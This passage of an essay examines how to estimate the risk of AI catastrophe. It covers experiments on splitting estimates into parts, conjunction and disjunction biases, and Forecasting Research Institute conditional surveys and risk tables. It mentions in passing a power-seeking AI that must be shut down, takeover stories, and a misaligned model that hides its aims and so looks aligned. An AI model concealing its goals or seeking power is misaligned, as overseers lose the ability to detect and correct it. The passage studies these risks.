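Later evidence on superforecasters doesn't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. This is most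 relevant to the first premise, where the superforecasters were already more worried than Carlsmith. It affects their low second-stage estimate only if faster progress also makes dangerous systems harder to stop, which it plausibly does.

### What experiments on splitting have found

The most relevant experiments ask people to estimate quantities that can be checked in an almanac. MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. The table gives typical errors for six of the ten, where 2 means that estimates were off by a factor of two in either direction.

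| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and increased it for three of the four smaller ones. An earlier study that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed had a similar pattern. For six very large and uncertain quantities, splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3, but for five more familiar ones, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

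People have little sense of extreme numbers. When Armstrong and his colleagues once misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, other papers repeated the figure and no one questioned it. Splitting a question can replace one extreme number with several ordinary ones, but the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and the estimates shouldn't tend to err in the same direction. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition, since people were as unsure of each part as of the total and their errors weren't independent.

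The chance of an AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, which makes it a good candidate for splitting by one of MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions. They tested only large numbers, but they expected very small ones, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, to be hard to estimate too. The risk fits their other conditions less well, because people don't obviously know more about P(H given M) than about the risk as a whole, and misjudging how capable models are could make both factors too low.

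In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) treat each probability judgment as a measurement with random error and derive the error of the combined estimate from the properties of its parts. In their model, whether splitting the question helps depends on how noisy the judgments of the parts are compared with a direct answer.

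Splitting the question helps only if the product of the two estimates is typically more accurate than a direct estimate. Suppose a person's estimates of P(M) and P(H given M) are each typically off by a factor of two, for independent reasons. Their product is then typically off by a factor of about 2.7, so splitting helps if the person's direct estimate would be off by a factor of five, but not if it would be off by a factor of 2.5. If the two errors always go the same way, the product is off by a factor of four.

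Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested a different kind of split in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and in a split form. For the split form, they estimated how likely an answer was if a related event was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined these estimates mathematically. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire.

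This is encouraging for the full formula for total risk, which adds the branch with a misaligned model to the branch without one, but less so for the product alone. The full formula is a weighted average of the two branches, so their random errors partly cancel. Multiplying P(M) by P(H given M) involves no averaging, so it lacks this benefit. If the branches have equal weight and equally large independent errors, the weighted average has about 30% less error than either branch. But with a P(M) of 5%, the weights are 5% and 95%, and the error falls by only about 5%.

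### Judging "and" and judging "or"

People also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which is the opposite of the error Yudkowsky describes. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time. Most people preferred the second bet, even though it wins only 48% of the time. They seem to judge the whole chain by how likely each step is.

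*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people fail to multiply in this way. In everyday life, getting past one obstacle often suggests that a person can get past the next, as it did for Trump. People used to such cases may expect the same when drawing marbles, even though each draw is independent.

For AI risk, a direct estimate therefore isn't automatically better than a split one. Someone who has read a vivid account of an AI takeover may judge the whole story by how plausible each step sounds, and splitting the question would correct their estimate downward. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was higher than the 0.2% product of their medians, and the average direct answer in Bates's survey was also higher than the product of the six steps. We can't tell from either result whether the direct answers were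 too high or the products too low.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied what happens when people split a possibility into alternatives rather than steps. According to their *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although they are the same event. In their experiments, listing the ways an event could happen raised its judged probability, and listing what could happen instead lowered it.

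This effect could raise or lower estimates of P(H given M). Staff who first read a list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe will probably give a higher figure than staff who first read a list of eight safeguards. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask staff how many of 10,000 futures end in catastrophe instead of asking for a percentage.

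Adding up alternatives can also exaggerate a risk, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose each of eight separate routes to catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, but staff who don't want to seem overconfident estimate each at 1%. Their total is then about 8% instead of about 0.8%. So a company that follows Soares's advice to consider more routes needs to estimate small probabilities as carefully as Carlsmith's readers need to estimate large ones.

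### Conditional questions about AI risk

Estimating P(H given M) means answering a conditional question, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which conditional questions about AI are worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

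A question scores well if the forecaster expects the answer to change their view, so an event that would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen scores badly. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectually. It reached only about 6% of the maximum score, and a question about developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI reached under 2%. These forecasters didn't expect any single event to change their views much, but there were only eight of them, and they made difficult judgments very quickly.

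Such answers also allow a check on consistency. If someone estimates the risk at 2% with a misaligned model, 0.05% without one, and 0.1475% overall, those estimates imply that P(M) is 5%. If the same person says that P(M) is 20%, at least one of the four estimates has to change.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as much as they said they would. That would test Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little on events they only imagine. If forecasters predicted a small change after a warning sign but make a large one when they see it, their conditional estimates were too close to their original ones.

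The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from a survey it ran in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The unconditional figures are from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Deadline | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | No condition | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
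|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | | 10% |

With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later deadlines and by more than twelve for 2030.

The three columns fit together well. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the unconditional figure for 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, and the one for 2050 would imply 25%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because progress could also fall in between and these are again medians across people. But the agreement suggests that experts took the condition into account at least roughly.

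Like the takeover risks under Greenblatt's five plans, each of these figures still combines both stages. The forecasters' reasons mostly concern the second stage. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were likely. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts.

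Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer to estimating harm under stated deployment conditions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for different AI capabilities and safeguards. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests. A company could ask about a misaligned model in the same way, changing only the safeguards in the question.

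In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. According to its page on the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute also asks the models how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Asking models is much cheaper than surveying people, and AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But Scott Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, puts conditional forecasts first on a list of remaining challenges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Researchers can score an ordinary forecast once the deadline passes, but they can score a conditional one only if the condition comes true. With P(H given M), they may not even learn whether the condition came true, because a misaligned model that never acts on its aims can look exactly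 like an aligned one.
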